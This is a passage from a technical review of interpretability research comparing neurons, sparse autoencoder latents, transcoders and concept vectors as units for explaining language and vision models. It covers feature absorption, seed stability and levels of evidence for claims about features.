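The results favour directions that do not align with single neurons when someone already knows which concept to look for and has examples to fit the direction, but they do not favour a dictionary learned without labels. DAS had an advantage because it was the only method that fitted its units to the task instead of selecting them from a fixed set.

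The success of plain coordinates doesn't show that a concept lies on a single coordinate, because the mask can select many at once. This may also explain the apparent conflict with the finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits had to be much larger for MLP outputs than for SAEs. Their evaluation favoured small circuits, while the swap test doesn't penalise using many coordinates.

### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

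Both of these studies began with tasks that people had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses together, without specifying what they should do. The search had three steps:

1. For each of ten million prompts, score every MLP neuron at the last token by |h · ∂log p/∂h|, where h is its activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
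2. Connect pairs of neurons that appear together more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting network of connections into groups, and keep those with at most 128 neurons.

The researchers then tested the groups on new prompts. They measured the change in the model's predictions by the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities don't change. A group passed on a prompt if removing it caused a divergence of at least 0.7, and if keeping it while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers caused a divergence of at most 0.2. When removing the other neurons, the researchers also kept a few "always on" neurons that matter for a large share of prompts. They also checked that removing those layers' neurons, including the group, had a large effect, because otherwise any group in an unimportant layer could seem sufficient.

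One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons did almost nothing. Removing all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four always-on neurons caused a median divergence of only 0.053.

The six neurons can largely replace one another. With the other MLP neurons in their layers removed, ablating all six gave an average divergence of 4.56 on a sample of 100 prompts, but ablating any single one gave between 0.06 and 0.07. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time would probably conclude that none of the six mattered, so small effects in single-unit ablations, such as those by Morcos and colleagues, are weak evidence that a unit has no role. Other groups are less redundant. Removing one neuron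 from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

At least one group passed all the tests in one or more layers for 10.3% of held-out prompts. This fell to 3.3% when a group had to pass in at least twelve layers at once. In a smaller comparison, the groups covered 9.9% of prompts, but groups with their neurons shuffled covered 2.9%, so some of the coverage does not depend on finding the right groups. A group that passes accounts for the contribution of certain layers, not for the whole prediction.

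Most of the groups performed simple functions. Of the groups that a language model classified, 42% completed common phrases such as "each other", and under 4% retrieved information or did calculations. Shilov and colleagues suggest that it may be worthwhile to dedicate neurons to a function that is frequent and requires a precise answer, though they did not test this. The remaining prompts may still depend on small groups, because the method examines only the last token and can miss groups that are rare in its data.

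Shilov and colleagues also describe a study in which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to find the subspaces that Llama 3.1 8B uses for arithmetic, then selected neurons whose output weights aligned with them. They found 28 neurons in one layer that perform addition. The model also uses some of these neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Neurons and directions may thus describe different parts of one mechanism, in which the neurons do the calculation and the direction in the residual stream carries the result to later layers. Shilov and colleagues expect that some of their own groups repeatedly reinforce one or two shared directions.

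### Whether a circuit is the same from one example to the next

A circuit could pass faithfulness tests and still describe the task poorly if each example uses different units, or if all other tasks use the same ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both possibilities on six tasks in five models. They compared circuits of single MLP neurons with circuits of larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks).

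Each example's set contains the top 10% of units by attribution score. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of its examples' sets. Consistency is the average share of an example's set that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating another task's circuit.

| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
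|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency (median) | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity (percentage points) | Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Specificity (percentage points) | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of large components were therefore consistent but nearly useless for telling tasks apart. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but most of their neurons changed from example to example. In one exception, a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, ablating the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy.

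A small core of neurons could still be stable even though neurons have low consistency overall. The model with the fewest neurons had 229,376, so its top 10% is about 23,000 neurons, over a hundred times as many as in the agreement circuit. Even 3.9% of that is about 900 neurons, and ablating the recurring neurons reduced accuracy on most tasks. Many of the other 22,000 may have had scores too small to rank reliably. Still, consistency remained much lower for neurons than for components when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%, the smallest share they tried.

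In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE latents were only slightly more consistent than circuits of neurons and about equally specific. The choice of scoring method also had a large effect, so a list of the neurons a model uses for a task depends partly on the method used to find them. For the same task, the two methods' neuron circuits had an overlap of only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical circuits.

### Why a sparse circuit can contain polysemantic neurons

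A circuit can be sparse even if the layer has superposition and every neuron in the circuit is polysemantic. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and represents 5,000 features, each spread over three neurons. A task that depends on one of these features needs only three neurons, although the average neuron takes part in 15 features. The circuit would not be sparse if each feature were spread over hundreds of neurons, so the results of Arora and colleagues count against very widely distributed representations, at least for the behaviours they tested.

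Their agreement circuit contains both clear and mixed neurons. One neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another has positive activations at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative activations on plural nouns and verbs in other languages, so both signs relate to grammatical number but occur on different patterns. A third neuron scored highly at the subject of the sentence, but its automatic description mentions chemical production processes. That description may be wrong, but the experiment could not check this, because intervening on a neuron in agreement sentences only shows what it does in those sentences. Sparse probing has the same limitation.

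The specificity Li and Subramani found is some evidence against extensive sharing, but only among six tasks. A neuron that passes this test could still serve many behaviours they did not examine.

Researchers can also train a model so that its neurons have less opportunity to combine features. Arora and colleagues cite *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao and colleagues (2025) train language models with most of their weights set to zero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes its possible inputs and effects easier to trace. A neuron can still combine unrelated features, since even two incoming connections can bring in two unrelated concepts. A clear circuit in such a model also does not show that the neurons of an ordinary model are equally clear, because restricting the weights may have changed how the model represents its features.

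## Whether learned directions are found or made by the method

Everyone who studies the same trained model works with the same neurons, but learned directions come from a separate training run, for which researchers choose the number of directions, the sparsity rule and the random starting weights. If the directions are features of the network, these choices should make little difference to which directions are learned.

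### Splitting, absorption and the size of the dictionary

The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depend on its width. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a case from Bricken and colleagues in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. This is called feature splitting, and it may be harmless, because a more detailed description need not contradict a coarser one.

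Feature absorption is more misleading, because a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example from Chanin and colleagues. An SAE may have one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion", and the general latent may then stay inactive on "lion".

The sparsity penalty can produce this gap. Suppose the layer represents "starts with L" and "lion" along perpendicular directions, and the word "lion" has a strength of 1 on each. Reconstructing its activations with two separate latents takes a total strength of 2. A single latent halfway between the two directions takes only 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The "starts with L" latent is then inactive on "lion", and anyone who read only that latent would wrongly conclude that the layer did not represent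 the word's first letter.

Leask and colleagues tested whether an SAE of some width gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If a latent improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One was for the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smallest SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose from 2.23 to 2.52.

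Small sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries are incomplete, but large ones can combine features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can describe any coloured shape by using two at a time. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary is sparser because only one latent needs to be active at a time, but the network has no separate feature for blue squares.

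To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each latent in the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. The unexplained variance may include something specific to Einstein, so the experiment does not show that the network lacks a feature for him. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose an SAE width that suits their task, and they leave open whether canonical units exist.

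Splitting also has a geometric limit, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* derives for SAEs with a ReLU. The activations that switch on a given set of latents form a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the activations for adult dogs surround those for puppies, any set of latents that is active together on every adult dog will also be active on the puppies, so adding latents cannot separate the two.

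### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs of the same width on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7.

By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

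Some of the latents without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The closest available match in the other run responded to characters embedded in longer words. This might mean that the network has more features than an SAE has room for, and that each run learns a different selection. If every run drew from the same fixed set, wider dictionaries should overlap more, because each would cover more of the set, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlapped less. Longer training increased the overlap, so part of the disagreement may come from training the wide SAEs too briefly.

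The SAE's design also affects how much the results depend on the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to earlier work's use of smaller dictionaries and the original SAE design. In their comparison, the original design was more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents.

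Two SAE training runs can learn different latents that span the same subspace. Suppose a network represents something in a plane, and one run covers the plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees while another places them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent is then 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that different runs on synthetic data with known features recovered the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them into different latents. In trained models, the latents that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Instability may therefore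 matter less in practice than the overlap figures suggest, but a latent should be checked for reappearance across seeds before it is named as a feature of the model.

### SAEs close to their random starting point

An SAE can also score well without learning its directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to compare fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at its random starting values, and with a version whose decoder could move only slightly. The restricted versions remained competitive on the paper's evaluation metrics across three SAE designs. Even in ordinary training, one SAE's reconstruction had mostly stopped improving after 10% of the steps, while its decoder directions had barely turned.

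With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each direction should be active, so the restricted SAEs were not wholly random. Even so, they had little chance to learn the network's own features and scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs. These scores are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found those features, though the result does not show that fully trained directions are meaningless. The BERT experiment described earlier is a similar reason for caution, because annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for neurons.

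### Transcoders and neurons with two signs

Comparing dictionaries with one another cannot show what their stable directions correspond to in the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore compared them with the neurons of the layer itself. They worked mainly with transcoders, which have the same form as SAEs but a different target:

f = act(W_enc x + b),  ŷ = W_dec f + c

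Here x is the input to an MLP, and training brings ŷ close to the MLP's output. An SAE would instead be trained to reconstruct x. Each feature in the list f has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. Researchers can replace an MLP with its transcoder and trace a prediction through the few features that are active.

A neuron in an MLP also reads from the input and writes to the output, so the two kinds of unit can be compared directly. But the models in this study have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two functions of the input:

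a = σ(g) u, with g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly gu. A small change in the input then affects the activation most along the direction u w_gate + g w_up. If g and u are both 3, this direction is 3(w_up + w_gate) and the activation is about 9. If g is 3 and u is −3, it is 3(w_up − w_gate) and the activation is about −9.

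A strongly active neuron responds to one input direction when its activation is positive and to another when it is negative, and its contribution to the output reverses with the sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units, so a layer of 10,240 neurons has 20,480 sign-split neurons. For each token, they keep only the most active of these, usually 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero.

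### Copies of neurons in thirteen transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a high cosine similarity to those of the same neuron. The threshold is usually 0.6 or 0.7. They examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and in most of them the neuron features formed a distinct cluster.

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but they are active much more often than the other features. The table shows Gemma 3 models, in a layer two thirds of the way through each model and with a threshold of 0.6:

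| Model size | Share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 billion | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27 billion | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Whether neuron features account for over half of the activity in late layers depends on the transcoder and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, their average share over the second half of each model's layers ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven of the 13 transcoders.

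Neuron features also behave like their neurons, in that a neuron's activation usually predicts very well whether its feature is active on a token. But in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron. Some features may therefore be cleaner versions of their neurons, with the weaker activations removed.

### The Jacobian test

For a given token, the Jacobian of an MLP records how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features:

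J = Σ d eᵀ

If a transcoder computes its output in the same way as the MLP, its Jacobian should be similar to the MLP's. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons, without any training, did at least as well as the full transcoder.

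The test somewhat favours copies of neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. Suppose a layer consists of three equally active neurons with perpendicular weights. Three features that copy them have a similarity of 1 to the MLP, while one feature that combines all three has 0.58. But a single copy also has 0.58, so a feature that faithfully combines a few neurons need not score worse than a copy. In the transcoder, the other features did score worse individually. The result concerns only small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether it holds for large interventions.

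### Which transcoder features survive a change of seed

Shabalin and Piotrowski also used different seeds to train pairs of TopK transcoders on this layer. As in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, a feature counted as reappearing only if its encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7.

| Width of the dictionary | Reappear with another seed | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
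| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Most of the stable features in the smaller dictionaries were neuron features. Widening the dictionary from 256,000 to a million features added only 1,600 stable ones, for a total of 22,000. Fewer than half of these were neuron features, so it is partly a coincidence that the total is close to the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons.

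JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, gave a very different result. With 262,000 features, they had about 67,000 stable ones, of which at most 13,000 could be neuron features. The remaining 54,000 or more are strong evidence that transcoders can reliably find things other than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these features are.

The two designs also differ in how far training moves the features. In a TopK transcoder, the encoders of features that matched a neuron became almost perpendicular to their random starting directions, while the encoders of other features kept a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features moved substantially, whether or not they matched a neuron. The instability of TopK features may therefore come more from incomplete learning than from a lack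 of other structure in the layer.

The number of neuron features also depends on where training starts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of encoders with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with similar reconstruction. Dictionaries with very different directions can therefore imitate the same layer about equally well. Since starting at neurons can make nearly every feature resemble a neuron, the neuron features that training reaches from random directions are more informative evidence.

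Disappearing between runs is weak evidence that a unit is unreal, as a further experiment shows. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new MLP to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, with the same design and number of neurons. The new MLP had room for an exact copy of every original neuron, but only 72.6% of the originals had a match above 0.7.

### Reconstructing a layer and preserving the output

Transcoders usually reconstruct a layer better than its most active neurons do, but a better reconstruction does not always preserve the model's predictions better. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained, and predictions by the KL divergence between the original model and the model using the reconstruction. On Gemma 3 4B, the most active neurons initially did badly on both. After they trained a linear map to correct the neurons' combined output, the neurons'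 KL divergence fell below the transcoders', but their reconstruction error remained much higher.

They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison is not entirely even, because they trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence itself, while transcoders are normally trained only to reproduce the layer's output. A transcoder with the same correction might close the gap.

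The results for transcoders were more favourable when circuits were compared. In circuits of the size researchers usually work with, 10 to 100 active units per token, transcoders from the Gemma Scope collection accounted for more of the model's computation than neurons did, but TopK transcoders did not.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test to compare how interpretable neurons and transcoder features are. A language model read ten text excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then decided which unit a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used the excerpts that activated each unit most strongly, but noticeably worse when it used excerpts from the whole range of activations. The test therefore supports the interpretability of neurons only at their strongest activations, where earlier experiments with top images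 had already shown that a neuron can look deceptively clear.

### Addition in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found 28 neurons for addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski used these neurons to check transcoders against a known mechanism. From a transcoder with about 131,000 features, they selected the 87 that write to the same subspace as the neurons. Of these features, 63 had decoders close to one of the neurons, and most also had similar patterns of activity across different sums. The other 24 matched less well.

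| Units removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| Only the 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| Only the 24 others | No noticeable change |

The 63 closely matched features clearly take part in addition. Removing the other 24 alone has little effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training. But removing both groups lowers accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing only the 63, so the 24 must carry something useful that becomes important once the others are missing, much as the six neurons for "an" could replace one another. Neuron features explain a large part, but not all, of how this transcoder represents addition.

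In Gemma 3 4B, neurons also matched features that track how far along a line of text the model is. Seven of the eight clearest features of this kind in one layer followed the activity of a single neuron. Under a looser definition that covered the whole model, only 27 of 142 features had weights that matched a neuron.

### Word pairs, early layers and a clean "red"

Word pairs such as "social security" and "public health" are the clearest case in which a transcoder represents concepts that single neurons do not. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best distinguished it from similar text, then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of the selected features and none of the selected neurons.

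A standard probing score would not have shown this difference. Probes using a few neurons at a time separated the word pairs from the other examples almost perfectly. On 113 broader classification tasks, the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature in every model tested. A neuron can score well on such a test even if it is most active on something else, as with the neuron for paper titles described earlier. Because of this weakness, which Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge, the check on each unit's strongest example is better evidence here.

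The advantage on word pairs also depended on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the neurons matched 0.6% of the pairs and an ordinary TopK transcoder matched 2.6%. A transcoder trained with the additional requirement that smaller parts of its dictionary also reconstruct the layer matched 21.7%. One training method may find features that another misses, or it may create units for combinations that are common in the text but that the model does not treat as units. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure which explanation is right.

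More neurons may reduce the need for learned directions. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model with many neurons per layer, and the neurons that run only on some tokens matched 20.1% of the word pairs without any transcoder. This fits the earlier prediction that such models need less superposition, though a result from one model and one kind of feature does not test it directly.

Among the units that matter for a prediction, neuron features are generally less common in early layers than in late ones. In circuits from Gemma 3 4B with 25 features per token, neuron features made up 56% of the units in the last third of the layers and 15% in the first third. Across the models, the early share never exceeded 33%. This agrees with the sparse probing results, in which early layers often represented compound words through several polysemantic neurons. Evidence from late layers therefore cannot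 justify using single neurons throughout a model.

The case of "red" shows how a learned direction can make mixed neurons clearer. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active. One responded to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had a feature that was active only on "red". Its decoder was approximately

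0.49 × red/transparent + 0.40 × colours + 0.21 × red/teddy + 0.18 × a fourth neuron

This combination had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the feature's decoder, compared with 0.58 for the red/transparent neuron alone. The feature seems to pick out the meaning the neurons share. However, the circuits from Gemma Scope transcoders on the same model and prompt contained only copies of the individual neurons, so a clean "red" that was available in one dictionary was missing from the circuit in another.

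Shabalin and Piotrowski limit their main claims to models with 1 to 27 billion parameters that use all their neurons on every token. They mostly used English text and examined strong activations on single tokens. They did not ask people to judge the units, and they could not interpret features that combine dozens or hundreds of neurons. Their work is a good reason to compare any learned feature with the nearest neuron before calling it a discovery, but it does not rule out real features that no single neuron represents.

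### Whether neurons recur when the network is retrained

Neurons pass the seed tests above automatically, because those tests retrain the dictionary and leave the network unchanged. An equivalent test for neurons is to retrain the network from different random starting weights. If a neuron's meaning depends on those weights, the neuron is partly a product of training too, even though everyone who studies the finished model will find it.

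In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared the neurons of five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, using activations on 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of the neurons were universal, meaning that neurons in the other models consistently activated on the same inputs. These universal neurons usually had clear interpretations.

This figure is far below the 30–42% overlap between SAEs, but it does not show that neurons are less reliable than latents. Retraining a whole network changes much more than retraining a dictionary on fixed activations, and the studies measured similarity differently. A fair comparison would take independently trained networks and match both their neurons and their learned directions by activity on the same text.

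Such a comparison could favour directions. If one network represents fur and water on separate neurons, and another represents them along the two diagonals between its neurons, both have the same features, but no neuron in one has an exact counterpart in the other. The results of de Varda and colleagues suggest that real language models mostly differ in this way, with only a slight preference for shared axes. *Complete or Sparse* also reported that clearer neurons tend to have closer matches in other systems.

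A neuron can be a good unit for explaining its own network even if few other networks have a similar one. Someone auditing a particular model needs to know what that model computes, and its neurons take part in the computation whether or not another training run would reproduce them. Whether a neuron recurs across networks matters more for applying its description to another model, or for arguing that it reflects a concept that networks generally learn from the data.

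## What each choice of unit allows an explanation to claim

Five kinds of claim are common in explanations built on neurons or directions: "this unit means X", "the model used X here", "the model did not use X", "removing this unit removes X and nothing else", and "these are all the concepts". Each kind needs different evidence, and the typical mistakes depend on whether the unit is a neuron or a direction.

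### The watermark on the safe

The VGG-16 that used watermarks as a clue to the class "safe" is a good test of all five. Achtibat and colleagues started with a picture of a safe whose heatmap was brightest across the middle, where the photograph has a watermark. They ranked the channels of one layer by the relevance that CRP traced through them to this area. They then set the 20 highest-ranked channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four most likely classes. The channels had contributed to the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without them.

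Channel 361 was one of the most relevant, so the researchers looked for other classes that relied on it. They found similar watermarks, some of which were hard to see, in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. For pumas and spider webs, the channel responded to whiskers and threads, which are legitimate clues.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, applied here to the watermark:

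| Level | What researchers have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better with the layer's activations than without them | A classifier trained on the activations detects watermarks better than guessing |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance | A linear probe leaves at most 5% of the variance in watermark strength unexplained |
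| 3. Identification | The method finds the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and length | A learned direction matches the one along which the network represents watermarks |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations | The network still classifies safes in the same way |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing the watermark direction lowers the score for "safe" |
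| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to build it | The explanation predicts what happens when someone adds a watermark to a picture of a mop |

Reaching one level does not imply reaching those below it. Neurons trivially reach level 4, because replacing a layer's activations with themselves changes nothing, but this doesn't show what the neurons represent. Shi and colleagues don't place the five sentences on their scale, but their definitions suggest where each belongs.

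### "This unit means X"

For this to be true, the unit must be active when X is present and inactive when X is absent. That is a level 2 claim in which the unit itself is the decoder. When people say it about a learned direction, they often also mean the level 3 claim that the network has a feature of its own along that direction.

The usual mistake with a neuron is to name it after only some of the inputs that activate it. For example, the name "watermark detector" fits channel 361 on pictures of safes but not on pictures of pumas.

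A CAV is named after the concept that the user's example images illustrate, but it can also encode other concepts those images share. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes. CAVs for attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "mustache", pointed in similar directions. Using the "necktie" CAV in an image generator to add a tie to a face also added a moustache and glasses.

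To separate the concepts, they trained all the CAVs together with a penalty on overlap:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how badly the CAVs fit the labelled images. Each row of C is a CAV of length 1, so CCᵀ contains the overlaps between all pairs of CAVs, and I is the identity matrix. Two CAVs with an overlap of 0.6 add 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 to the penalty, while perpendicular ones add nothing. The number α sets the balance between fit and separation.

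After 300 rounds of training, the CAVs were perpendicular or nearly so, and on average they still distinguished images with a concept from images without it about as well as before. Some concepts became easier to detect, "pale skin" most of all, and others became harder, especially "young". The new necktie CAV added a tie while changing the face much less than the old one did.

The method requires the directions to be perpendicular, so finding them perpendicular reveals nothing about the network. If the network represents beards and moustaches along overlapping directions, as it might in superposition, perpendicular CAVs cannot match both. Erogullari and colleagues assume far fewer concepts than neurons, so their CAVs can all be perpendicular, but this doesn't mean that the network's own features are. The method therefore produces more selective CAVs but doesn't establish a level 3 claim.

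A practical test of an SAE latent's name is whether the latent detects the named concept in new data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers. They then tested whether these probes would help someone who already used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods.

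With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. The procedure produced no meaningful average gain when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. When some training labels were wrong or the test inputs differed from the training inputs, SAE probes did no better on average than ordinary logistic regression on the activations.

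One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. The eight latents that best separated the training examples included one described as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the latent for living rooms improved the probe's performance on altered test inputs. A latent can therefore help classify the examples in one dataset without representing the concept the task is meant to detect.

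Wu and colleagues reached a similar result on 500 concepts in *AxBench* (2025), as Shi and colleagues report. Linear probes and differences of averages, both fitted to labelled examples, detected the concepts better than SAE latents did. For the smaller of the two models, the researchers had to use an SAE trained on a different version of the model, which may have put the SAE at a disadvantage.

These comparisons favour fitted directions when someone can already name the concept and provide examples. They do not measure the main advantage of an SAE, which is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for.

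A latent can also have the same direction as a feature but fail to detect it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bal (2026) on artificial data with known features. Of 22 features whose directions closely matched a latent's, 2 had a latent that was never active when the feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, as many as 17 did. The directions of these latents would support a level 3 claim, but their activity would not support the sentence "this latent is active when X is present".

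### "The model used X here"

This is a level 5 claim about one input. Relevance scores alone can't establish it because they depend on the choice of units, as shown by the two earlier explanations that both added up to 5.

Achtibat and colleagues went further by setting channels to zero. Their experiment supports the claim that these channels contributed to the prediction for this picture. It is weaker evidence that the network used the watermark, because the same channels can respond to other thin white lines. The researchers reduced this risk by selecting channels for their relevance in the area of the watermark. A more direct test would be to remove the watermark from the photograph and check whether the channels' activity and the score for "safe" both fall.

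A different mistake is to take a positive sensitivity to a CAV as showing that the network used the concept in a particular picture. The score for "safe" can rise by 2 for each unit of movement along a watermark CAV even when the picture has no watermark. To estimate the watermark's contribution to a particular prediction, we also need its strength in that picture, compared with a suitable baseline. If the two strengths are the same, the estimated contribution is zero.

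Knowing what activates a learned direction may also reveal little about its effect. Shi and colleagues report a preliminary experiment from *Circuits Updates* (2026) in which a language model saw groups of three to five transcoder latents with similar top examples and had to identify the one that would change the output in a given way. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the top examples and 0.381 when it also saw the later latents that each one connected to. The first score was expected, because the researchers had chosen groups that were hard to tell apart by their examples, but the experiment shows that latents with similar top examples can have different effects.

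### "The model did not use X"

To support this claim with neurons, a researcher has to consider groups of neurons as well as single ones. Suppose a watermark contributes 5 of the 20 points in a "safe" score, spread evenly across 100 channels. In each channel, the watermark accounts for only 0.05 points, or 0.25% of the score, so no channel would stand out as a watermark detector. This may have happened in the skin cancer classifier described earlier.

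CAVs have a different weakness, because a failed linear classifier rules out only linear access to a concept, in one layer and with one set of examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues state the usual, stronger assumption that a model has not adequately learned a concept if its activations do not separate the concept's images from random ones. But researchers may miss even a linear representation if they define the concept differently from how the network represents it, as happened with the Othello model.

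A probe can detect information in a layer even if training has not taught the network to use it. Shi and colleagues describe a study of chess models in which probes scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights from the activations of an untrained network. Castling rights depend partly on how far the game has progressed, which the probe could infer from the moves.

With an SAE, absorption can make it look as if the model did not use a concept. Chanin and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B, according to Shi and colleagues. A latent for words beginning with S was inactive on "short", while another latent responded to the word itself. Switching off the latent for "short" reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (units of the model's raw output score). Every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5 logits.

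A watermark could disappear from an SAE-based explanation in the same way if one latent responded to "safe with a watermark". The watermark could also be in the reconstruction error, in which case removing every latent with a relevant name would not remove it.

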